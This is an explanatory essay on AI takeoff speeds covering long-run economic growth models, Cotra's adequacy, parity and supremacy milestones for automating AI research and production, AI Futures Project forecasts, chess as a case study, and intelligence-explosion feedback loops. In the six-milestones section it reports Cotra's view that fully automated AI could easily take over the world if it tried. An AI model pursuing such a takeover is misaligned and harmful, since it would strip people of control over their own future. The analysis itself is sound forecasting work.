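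*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually and still fail the test, because AI's share of the economy might be tiny until just before it took over. The objection is correct in principle, but it requires AI's share to rise very steeply. Suppose AI accounts for 1% of world output and everything else grows at 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, total growth in successive years is about 5%, 9%, 19%, 42%, 86% and 137%. The economy completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins, so the change counts as slow. If AI's output instead grows tenfold every year, a one-year doubling begins early in the second year, when the economy is only about a quarter larger than it was four years earlier, so the change counts as fast.

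Kokotajlo applied the same idea to the past. For each doubling of the world economy, he checked whether an earlier doubling had taken no more than four times as long. He found only two exceptions, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, a period that includes the beginning of farming. The second is less certain because the records are sparse. The industrial revolution is not an exception, so by this test it was gradual, even though it was large enough to meet Karnofsky's standard.

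### Separate growth modes or one accelerating curve?

Stages are a natural way to divide history if growth has moved in jumps. A threshold such as 30% growth can still mark a stage if growth has risen smoothly, but someone has to choose the number.

The economist Robin Hanson made the main case for jumps in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), which describes two million years of world output as a few modes of growth, each with a steady doubling time. The economy grew a few hundred times larger in each mode, and each mode was about a hundred times faster than the one before. A version from May 2000 fits two models to the data, one that adds the modes together and one that lets them blend.

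| Mode | Doubling time when modes are added | Doubling time when modes blend |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The unnamed mode is awkward. It matches no way of life that historians recognise, and Hanson thinks it is only there because simple addition makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. The blended model, which Hanson prefers, does without it. It combines the output of an old mode, $x$, with that of a new one, $y$, as

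$$C(x, y) = (x^a + y^a)^{1/a}$$

The value of $a$ controls how sudden the transition is. When $a$ is 1, the outputs add up. When $a$ is very large, the economy switches to the new mode almost at once, and when it is close to zero, the switch is extremely slow. The best fit is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other because better farms freed workers for factories and industrial technology improved the farms.

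Even the leading model of separate growth modes has a blurred boundary at the industrial revolution. In the blended model, industry's contribution overtakes that of the older economy only in 2020. Growth should then keep rising towards a doubling every 6.3 years, or nearly 12% a year. There is no sign of this yet, as output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

At Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, tried to describe the last 12,000 years with a single curve. Its basic equation makes the growth rate depend on the size of the economy:

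$$\frac{\dot{y}}{y} = s\,y^{B}$$

Here $y$ is world output, $\dot{y}$ is how fast it is increasing, and $s$ is a constant. The growth rate is steady if $B$ is zero and rises as the economy gets larger if $B$ is above zero. The technical version, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), estimates $B$ at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

With that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes only 68% as long as the last. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next three take about 14, 9 and 6. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years, at the end of which the curve reaches infinity.

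Roodman argues that growth accelerates because everyone can use the same idea at once. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills in a generation, which doubles its output. If it also doubles its technology, it gets twice as much from each of those inputs, so output quadruples. The next generation then has four times as much to invest. Its inputs and technology each triple, and output rises ninefold.

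Roodman added random shocks and simulated thousands of possible histories, since plagues and lucky inventions can shift history by centuries. Growth exploded before 3000 BC in one simulation and still had not exploded by AD 5000 in others. When the simulations started from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result to mean that the model breaks down at some point, and that the economy is less stable than it has appeared over two centuries of fairly steady growth. Output could shoot up, most plausibly because of AI, or it could collapse. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up to the model, output collapsed instead of exploding.

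Roodman also tested whether the industrial revolution was only a random fluctuation around the long-run growth curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Even when he included later data, growth up to 1870 and 1913 was again unusually fast for the model, and growth since 1990 has been unusually slow. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century probably did break with the past. The recent slowdown is just as hard to reconcile with the model. To reach infinity in 2047, output would have to double between 2019 and about 2028, which takes growth of around 8% a year.

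Each model has a weakness that the other avoids. Hanson's curves fit the data closely, with an average error of under 2%, compared with 10% for the simple accelerating curve he tried, but they have more adjustable parameters. Adding the modes together also implies, if taken literally, that industry was already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, in amounts too small to notice. Hanson suggests, more plausibly, that a faster mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or level of technology. Roodman's curve has a theory of why growth speeds up, but it misses the two most recent changes of pace.

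### Can the early data decide between them?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) argues that nobody knows enough about growth before the industrial revolution to choose. Garfinkel found that a well-known set of population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC, in a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, came from one speculative paragraph in an older book.

This is a problem for both models, because almost everyone was poor until about 1800, and economists estimate early output largely from population. Roodman's first figure, for 10,000 BC, is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The most widely used population figures include some guesses, as their compilers jokingly admitted.

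Garfinkel fitted an accelerating curve to population data up to 1700 and estimated that the exponent corresponding to $B$ was between about −0.2 and 0.5. Zero means steady growth and 0.5 means strong acceleration, so the data are compatible with either. Roodman's much more precise estimate uses data on output and includes the last three centuries, when everybody agrees that growth sped up. Garfinkel concludes that a single transition around the industrial revolution explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration.

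Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to the size of the economy, so that $B$ equals 1, but any value above zero eventually produces an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that whether $B$ is above zero was the more important question, though he still thought the data too poor to answer it.

In an exchange under Garfinkel's post, Christiano agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are nearly useless. An error of 50% in the population estimate for AD 1 could erase the apparent acceleration, and the real error may be larger. But he thought people should fall back on the simpler theory when the data are bad, and for him that is one noisy accelerating curve. A theory with three separate growth modes needs about twice as many parameters. It also fits very badly after 1500, the period with the best data. Christiano suspected that people take the three modes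 seriously because they grew up hearing about an agricultural and an industrial revolution.

Garfinkel answered that the eras differ in much more than growth. Nomadic foragers can't accumulate much capital. Farming societies got almost all their energy from plants and animals, few of their people could read, and organised research played virtually no part in their growth. Modern countries also show that growth can surge when a barrier such as bad government disappears. A transition lasting a few centuries would also fit the data since 1500 well, and the one-off arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused part of the early rise in population.

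Christiano's best reply was that if all seven things on Garfinkel's list changed, there has to be a reason why they changed together, or the total would rise smoothly. Garfinkel pointed to accounts in which one change sets off another. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and the machines made organised research worthwhile. This chain is plausible, but Garfinkel admits that such accounts are never fully satisfying.

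Garfinkel is right about the evidence before 1500, and Roodman's own test supports a break in the nineteenth century. But Hanson's model also requires steady growth within each earlier era, and neither point establishes that. Garfinkel thinks growth before industrialization was probably irregular, with some rough upper limit on its speed.

### Should anyone expect another step?

Hanson's method forecasts the fastest growth. If the next growth mode outpaces industry by as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors, the blended model has the economy doubling every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The model that adds the modes gives a doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of 19% a year, just below Cotra's range.

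Hanson acknowledges that his estimates of timing are weaker than those of speed. His start date for the next mode is 1963, 1976, 1996, 2032, 2066 or later, depending on which earlier mode he used as a guide. Both kinds of estimate rest on three or four past modes, and the next one might not follow their pattern.

Roodman's curve accelerates continuously, with no distinct next step. Growth passes 30% a year before the curve explodes, and *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* gives even odds of reaching that rate by 2043. Predictions of this kind have a poor record. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population, and it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date passed three weeks ago. Population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half.

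Garfinkel, despite his scepticism, leaves room for another jump in growth. He reasons that if growth has jumped twice in human history, a simple extrapolation gives better than even odds of at least one more, though no estimate of when. Christiano sums up his own reading of the record as "maybe, maybe not", which he considers an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. Karnofsky similarly argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that a history of separate growth modes would somewhat weaken his case for explosive growth this century, but would still show that the growth rate can change enormously.

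The recent slowdown is the strongest argument against extending the curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth fell well behind the accelerating trend during the twentieth century. Davidson attributes the slowdown to a broken feedback loop. For most of history, more output meant more food, more people and therefore more ideas. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. Because new ideas also get harder to find, such an economy needs a growing population just to keep growth steady.

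This explains both the long acceleration and the steadier growth since about 1880, and it gives a specific reason to expect another step. If machines could do the work of people, including research, extra output could again buy extra workers, who would raise output further. The forecast then depends much more on what AI can do than on population estimates for 5000 BC.

Some economists doubt that even a steady growth rate is normal. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, and most theories assume that it grows by a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds strong evidence across countries and periods that it grows by a constant amount instead. A gain of two points a year is 2% growth when productivity is at 100, but only 1% when it reaches 200.

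This conflicts with both Hanson's steady modes and Roodman's acceleration, but it still allows for steps. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023), finds that the yearly gain increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Those could be three new stages in under 300 years, where Hanson has one. But if growth slows between steps, AI would have to cause a very large step for growth to reach 30% a year.

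Hanson's model also suggests that early signs of a new growth mode should appear in parts of the old economy that grow faster than the rest, long before the new mode affects total output. In 1750 world output took about a century to double, but the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years, roughly the pace the whole economy reached in the twentieth century. Most fast-growing activities don't start a new stage, because they slow down once they reach the limits of the economy around them. A sector is a better candidate if it can keep growing without more workers from the rest of the economy.

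## When could AI do a sector's work without people?

No major sector of the economy has ever been able to run without people. Farmers today have seed drills and combine harvesters that medieval peasants lacked, but if they all stopped working tomorrow, the machines would sit idle and people would starve, as they would have in the Middle Ages. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) asks when this will change and defines three thresholds: adequacy, parity and supremacy. Each compares what a sector produces when people and AI work together with what one of them would produce alone.

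### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Suppose the people and AI systems at a research company together produce 100 units of work a year. If the company switched off the AI, the people would produce 40. The thresholds the company has crossed depend on how much the AI would produce if all the people left.

| Output of AI alone | Effect of removing people | Effect of removing AI | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
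| 0 | −100% | −60% | None |
| 5 | −95% | −60% | Past adequacy |
| 45 | −55% | −60% | Past parity |
| 75 | −25% | −60% | Edge of "full automation" |
| 105 | +5% | −60% | Past supremacy |

Adequacy is the point at which AI alone can produce anything at all. If a company lost all its people and its output fell from 100 units to 5, the company would be ruined, but the 5 units would be unprecedented, because output without people has always been zero.

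Parity is the point at which losing the AI would do more damage than losing the people. At parity, people will probably still be better than AI at many important tasks, and handing those tasks over would hurt.

Supremacy is the point at which removing the people would raise output. If $J$ is joint output, $H$ is the output of people alone and $A$ is the output of AI alone, the three thresholds are

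$$\text{adequacy: } A > 0 \qquad \text{parity: } A > H \qquad \text{supremacy: } A > J$$

Suppose people and AI together produce $J$, AI alone produces $A$, and people alone produce $H$. Removing the people reduces output by $J - A$, and removing the AI reduces it by $J - H$. The second loss is larger whenever $A$ is larger than $H$, so the test for parity doesn't depend on joint output.

The two losses can add up to more than 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Cotra guesses that farms would lose well over 90% of their yield without machinery, but they would lose all of it without people.

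The table uses "full automation" as Cotra defined it earlier, in her January 2026 forecasts for Planned Obsolescence. AI research would count as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She admitted that the 25% threshold was arbitrary, and gave full automation a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2026.

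She now describes the full automation test as somewhat more demanding than parity, but this depends on how much people could produce alone. In the example, AI alone reaches parity at just over 40 units and passes the full automation test at just over 75, which is a large gap. If people alone could produce 80 units, AI alone would pass the test at 76 and still be short of parity.

The 25% line also depends on how one measures output. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, so finding better algorithms twice as fast takes four times the labour. Losing 25% of the pace of discovery then means losing about 44% of the labour, since 0.75 squared is 0.56. An analyst who measured discoveries would put a company with that loss at the edge of full automation, while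 one who measured labour would put it well short. The three newer thresholds, adequacy, parity and supremacy, are better than the 25% line they replaced because both analysts would agree on them, since squaring two positive numbers never changes which is larger.

The table keeps joint output at 100 for simplicity, but better AI would also make the people who use it more productive. Suppose joint output rises to 300 while people alone can still produce only 40. AI reaches parity when it can produce 41 units alone, but removing the people would still cut the company's output by 86%. A sector could therefore reach parity while its people were still indispensable, because the AI would be indispensable too.

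### Why people must have a cost

Supremacy requires more than AI becoming good enough. If a team could ignore its human members without any loss, it could always do at least as well as the AI alone by letting the AI decide everything, so removing the people could never raise output.

Cotra uses chess as an example. A person with a chess program can draw against another program by playing whatever moves their own program suggests, so the person neither helps nor hurts. But if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, paying the person wastes money.

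In a company, the cost of keeping people could be their wages. Suppose a company spends 10% of its budget on people and the rest on AI, and the AI produces one unit of output for each 1% of the budget. The AI then produces 90 units. If the people add 15, the total is 105, and firing them to buy more AI would lower it to 100. If they add only 5, the total is 95, and firing them would raise it to 100. A sector can therefore cross the threshold while people still contribute, as long as they add less than the AI their wages could buy.

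Requiring human approval also slows the work. An AI system that does a day's work in ten minutes and then waits overnight for approval spends nearly all its time waiting.

Bad rules could make a sector appear to reach supremacy early. If the law required a person to read every line of code before it ran, software companies might well produce more with no people than with people doing that job. But they might produce even more if those people talked to customers instead. A fair test compares AI alone with the best mixed team the sector could organise, which isn't necessarily the one it has.

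### The six milestones

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in April 2026, Cotra applies the three thresholds to two sectors, AI research and AI production, which she expects to set the pace for the rest. This gives six milestones. AI research is the work of making AI systems better. AI production is everything physical needed to build and run them, including chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, and power plants.

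| Milestone | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Within a couple of years, if not already | AI agents can already work for long periods, direct other agents and leave them notes |
| AI research parity | About two years later | AI systems keep improving after adequacy |
| AI research supremacy | Within one more year | Parity is like having millions of AI researchers instead of thousands |
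| AI production adequacy | After research supremacy | The AI that results can learn physical skills from far less data |
| AI production parity | As AI and robots spread | Factories have to build enough robots and other machinery for AI to operate |
| AI production supremacy | Last | AI has to master mining, electrical engineering, chipmaking and much else |

Counting from April 2026, the three research milestones fall in roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. Production adequacy is close to what Cotra elsewhere calls self-sufficient AI. In the Asterisk conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she thought such AI would more likely than not arrive within ten years.

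Cotra thinks that at the last milestone, people would be worse than useless for any physical goal whose success an alien could check, such as mining ore, generating energy or sending something into space. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

The argument depends mostly on two steps. The first is that AI goes from research parity to research supremacy within a year, which assumes that a huge increase in research labour speeds up progress enormously even though computing power for experiments grows more slowly. The second is the claim that production becomes mainly a matter of rollout once AI learns quickly enough. Robots would still have to be built, even if they could learn a task such as repairing a pump in an afternoon.

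Since April, the evidence has moved towards earlier dates for AI doing research without people. Cotra had already found some of her forecasts too cautious. In January she expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that within weeks a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was estimated at about 12 hours, up from about five, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. In November, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Cotra wrote that this pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

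Forecasters at the AI Futures Project use milestones similar to parity. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as AI good enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, which is parity for one part of AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to research as a whole. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI.

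This milestone is somewhat harder to reach than Cotra's parity, since few companies employ the world's best researchers. But the whole group now expects it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is about three years before the parity date implied by Cotra's April essay. As recently as August, the group's most bullish member gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

### Mixed teams and the history of chess

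In 2023 Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar proposed a simpler division. In their scheme, each area of activity starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform AI and AI helps little or not at all. It may then enter a "cyborg period", when people and AI have different strengths and a mixed team beats either alone. In the AI period, people contribute nothing or get in the way. At the time, Kulveit and Hadshar put programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) in the AI period. They classed broad jobs that require long-term planning, such as leading a company, as still in the human period.

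Kulveit and Hadshar's cyborg period covers most of Cotra's scale. The research company in the example is in this period whether AI alone can produce 5, 45 or 75 units, because in each case the mixed team does best. The period can also begin well before adequacy. Kulveit and Hadshar think global supply chains have been in a cyborg period for decades, though shipping software could not move a container without crane and lorry drivers. The AI period starts at about the same point as supremacy, or slightly before it, because its definition requires only that people add a negligible amount.

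Cotra's thresholds measure how much a sector still depends on people, while Kulveit and Hadshar focus more on who has power and when. During a cyborg period, people with AI can do more than people ever could before, and they still make the decisions. Kulveit and Hadshar therefore expect most of the important work on reducing AI's risks, and the main decisions about how to use AI, to happen then. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. They also acknowledge that some areas may never reach an AI period, and that others may skip the cyborg period or pass through it quickly.

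Chess is the best-documented case of an area that has gone through all three periods. Programs could play a complete game, though badly, by the late 1950s, so chess passed adequacy early. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. That year is a reasonable date for parity, since the best machine became stronger than the best person around then.

For years afterwards, people working with chess computers outplayed both people and computers playing alone. In 2005 a website ran a "freestyle" tournament in which players could use any help they liked. Mixed teams beat strong computers that played alone. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the tournament, defeating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov thought their method of working with the computers made up for their weaker chess. In a similar tournament in 2014, mixed teams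 won 53 games and computers alone won 42.

Some of the mixed teams' advantage in those totals may have come from better equipment, since entrants chose their own hardware and a mixed team could compare the suggestions of several programs. Still, the totals suggest that mixed teams kept an edge for around 17 years after Deep Blue's victory. According to Cotra, by 2026 computers alone would easily beat mixed teams in a contest for the most wins per dollar. In correspondence chess, where players have days to choose each move and may use programs, nearly all top games now end in draws because the programs play so well that a person can improve almost nothing.

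Chess took about 40 years to go from adequacy to parity, and probably at least 17 more to reach supremacy. For AI research, Cotra allows about two years for the first step and one year for the second. The main reason for the difference is that people improved the chess programs, at whatever pace they and computer hardware allowed, whereas AI systems that reach parity in AI research would do much of the work of improving themselves. If that feedback is as strong as Cotra thinks, the chess timetable is weak evidence about AI research. It is better evidence about sectors such as law or medicine, where AI's work doesn't directly improve AI, though faster progress in AI generally would shorten the cyborg period there too.

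Chess is also unusually easy to automate fully, because a program that can choose a legal move can play the whole game. Most jobs include steps that a machine can't do at all, and one such step can keep AI from reaching adequacy in a sector.

Suppose a laboratory's work has 100 necessary steps and AI can do 99 of them very well. Without people, the laboratory still produces nothing. Once AI can do the last step passably, the output of AI working alone could jump from nothing to more than people could produce by themselves, and the laboratory would cross adequacy and parity on the same day. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, such jumps may be common, and there may be no long period of barely adequate AI to serve as a warning.

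### Could anyone tell when a sector crosses a threshold?

Cotra concedes that adequacy is hard to detect, because no company would fire its whole staff and hand research over to AI systems that could only just do it. In April she thought that AI agents left to themselves would get hopelessly stuck within weeks, but she could also imagine tens of thousands of them writing terrible code for years and eventually advancing the field a little. The two outcomes would look the same for the first few months, so a test of adequacy needs a time limit, which her definition lacks.

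The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a smaller trial that uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 recorded steps since May 2024. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed.

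METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no confirmed improvement. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

The better models had passed adequacy on this one task. They made real progress without a person working alongside them, although they started from code that people had already refined. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but found many of them unoriginal.

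In the trial, parity between AI and people also depended on the budget, so a claim that AI has reached parity should state the budget. METR estimated the budget at which AI alone and people alone would achieve the same improvement. The estimates ranged from zero to $3,300, depending on the model. AI is the better buy only below that budget, so it can beat people on a sector's small projects and still lose to them on the large ones.

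For AI research as a whole, it is easier to estimate how much people would get done without AI than the reverse. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that progress at Anthropic is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If that is right, people alone would manage about 59% of the present pace. Anthropic would reach parity when AI alone could manage more than that, but nobody has a comparable estimate for AI alone. The 1.7 figure is rough, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

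Removing everyone at once is the right test for whether AI could carry on after a catastrophe, or whether a company's owners could do without their staff in a dispute. But it can badly mislead about jobs. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, and AI alone could produce 75 of its 100 units of output. If ten people who choose the research goals account for 20 of the remaining 25, the company could dismiss the other 990 and lose only 5% of its output, long before it reached supremacy. Cotra's picture of full automation in the January forecasts still includes people, who would set broad goals, each equivalent to several person-years of work, for teams of thousands of agents.

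A graded test would avoid this problem. In the Asterisk conversation, Cotra suggests asking how many people a given population of AIs would need to keep going, and whether those people would have to be experts or could follow the AIs' instructions. She expects weaker milestones of this kind to be more useful to policymakers than complete self-sufficiency. They would also be easier to observe, because companies change the size of their workforce all the time.

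The effect of removing people or AI also depends on how long everyone has to adjust. A farm that lost its tractors overnight would have no horses and nobody who knew how to plough with them, but after twenty years it would have both. Similarly, AI systems might do badly in an office designed for people and much better in one designed for AI.

People also get better at using AI. *What will be left for us to work on?* distinguishes between improvements in models, the products built on them, the first attempts to use those products, and the slower reorganisation of work that follows. In software, people first tried "vibe coding", letting the model write a program and hardly looking at the result, and then developed more careful ways to direct coding agents. Similarly, the two amateurs who won the chess tournament in 2005 had found a better way to work with the same programs everyone else used.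 Each such improvement raises the joint output of people and AI, which AI alone has to exceed to reach supremacy.

The boundaries of a sector are also unclear. If the leading AI company fired its technical staff, it would still rely on people at other companies to design its chips and keep the electricity on. "AI research adequacy" therefore means only that AI could do without human researchers. Even within a company, it can be hard to say who belongs to the sector. Someone who writes training software is clearly doing research, but a doctor who marks a model's medical answers is a less clear case. A company that counted the doctor as outside the sector could report parity earlier.

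AI production has almost no clear boundary as a sector, because it depends on so many other industries. Chip factories need chemicals, the chemicals need mines, the mines need trucks, and the trucks need roads and spare parts. By the time machines could do all of that work without people, they could run most of the physical economy.

Some sectors may never cross even the first threshold, because people are part of what customers are paying for. Computers have been much better than people at chess for decades, yet fans still follow tournaments between human players. Chess no longer needs people to produce the best moves, but without them it would lose nearly all its ticket sales and prize money.

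## How could automated AI research lead from AGI to superintelligence?

AI research is unlike other sectors because its product is better AI. If AI systems take over this research, they will produce better AI researchers, and Good's intelligence explosion could begin this way inside a company's research department.

Automated AI research could begin before anyone has built AGI. AI's abilities are so uneven that a system might run experiments brilliantly and still fail at things most people can do, such as remembering last week's conversation. The resulting progress could also stop well short of superintelligence if good ideas run out or there are too few chips to test them.

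### From an automated coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within three years. The group now forecasts with a mathematical model that has five main milestones.

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
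| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | The AI's lead over the company's best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, the AI's lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

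This bar for superintelligence is lower than Genewein and colleagues', because it compares the AI with individuals instead of large organisations. It is also hard to test because, if Lewis is right, no existing measure of AI capability can show that one lead is twice as large as another.

The model starts with coding. Lifland and colleagues originally forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. They concede that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, and the forecast depends heavily on the guess. In April, Kokotajlo's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut his requirement at 80% reliability from three years to one. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimates, that change alone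 brings the milestone forward by about six months.

Since August, the group has preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times as fast a company's engineers work with AI as without it. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group projects uplift minus one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today and uplift minus one doubles every six months, they will be twice as fast in six months, three times as fast in a year and five times as fast in eighteen months.

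Once AI does the coding, progress depends mostly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Suppose two companies each have enough chips for 100 experiments a month. One company's ideas work 2% of the time and the other's 6%. The second company makes three times as many discoveries, even if both can write the code instantly.

AI researchers with good research taste can build successors with even better taste, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ideas. If taste improves fast enough to make up for this, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. In some of the group's simulations, superintelligence follows the Superhuman AI Researcher within months, while in others progress stalls until the company gets more computing power. When the group published the model around the new year, Lifland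 gave a 30% chance of going from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and 60% within three.

| Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | AI passes human level in mid-2027 and is superintelligent by early 2028 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
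| August 2026 | 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 (whole group), 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The first row comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The forecasts then moved to later dates, more because the group changed its modelling than because AI progress was disappointing. They have since moved most of the way back, mainly because of METR's November report on Anthropic. From that report, Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Their November dates assume no large deliberate slowdown.

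In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz writes that Kokotajlo had given an acceleration like this about a 4% chance, and that Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The quality of a report matters a great deal when it can move a median by three years on its own.

### Three feedback loops

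The AI Futures model is mainly about software. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) point out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that AI could also improve itself through hardware. More or better chips let a company train larger models and run more copies of its AI researchers, even if the software stays the same.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
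| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and the use of computing power | About three months to train a new model | 10 trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to produce a new stock of chips | A further million-fold |
| Chip production | Builds and runs chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | A further 100,000-fold, and much more with solar power from space |

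The last column gives rough estimates of how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. The estimates are in terms of effective compute, which combines computing power with how efficiently software uses it.

Davidson and colleagues expect companies to close the software loop first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can record their own employees doing it. Chip design is also desk work, but experienced engineers at other companies teach much of the expertise directly to newer ones, and ideas have to be tested in physical experiments. They expect chip production to come last because it needs capable robots.

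Each new feedback loop through which AI speeds up its own progress adds to the ones already running. Three kinds of intelligence explosion are therefore plausible: one driven by software alone, one that also requires AI to improve chip technology, and a third that requires it to build the chips as well. A software explosion could be the most sudden, because a company could train twelve generations of models one after another in the three years it might take to build a chip factory.

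The kind of explosion also affects who gains power. A software explosion would favour whoever owns the chips and the algorithms, most likely in the United States. If AI progress also needed new factories, power would spread more widely, and countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, could play a large part.

### Does each improvement come faster than the last?

A feedback loop doesn't have to produce an explosion. AI that improves itself might still slow down, because each improvement is harder to find than the one before. The returns parameter, $r$, measures which effect is stronger. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much a company's AI can do with a given amount of computing power. If $S$ is software efficiency and $R$ is cumulative research, then

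$$S \propto R^{\,r}$$

In the simplest model, hardware is fixed and AI does all the research. To double $S$, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$, so each doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last. But a company with software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the work also goes twice as fast. The time for one doubling, compared with the time for the doubling before it, is therefore

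$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T_{\text{last}}} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last if $r$ is 1.2, and about 19% more if $r$ is 0.8.

Those percentages compound. Davidson and colleagues treat a thousandfold gain in effective compute, or about ten doublings, as one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Suppose the first doubling takes three months.

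| $r$ | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for the first thousandfold gain | Time for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183% longer | About 4,500 years | Never, in practice |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years | 35 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months | 6 months |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 8 months | Under two days |

Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 from earlier work by Davidson and Houlden, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI software run from 0.8 to 3.5. These ranges include almost every outcome, from a process that stalls immediately to one that ends within a year. Davidson and colleagues therefore give about even odds that software progress would accelerate on its own.

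They are more confident about hardware. Doubling all the inputs to chip research has historically produced about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Some of those inputs were laboratories and equipment, so doubling AI's thinking alone would achieve less, but probably still more than one doubling. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% if AI improves both software and chip technology, and at about 90% if it also builds the chips. These estimates don't account for regulation, war or other human interference.

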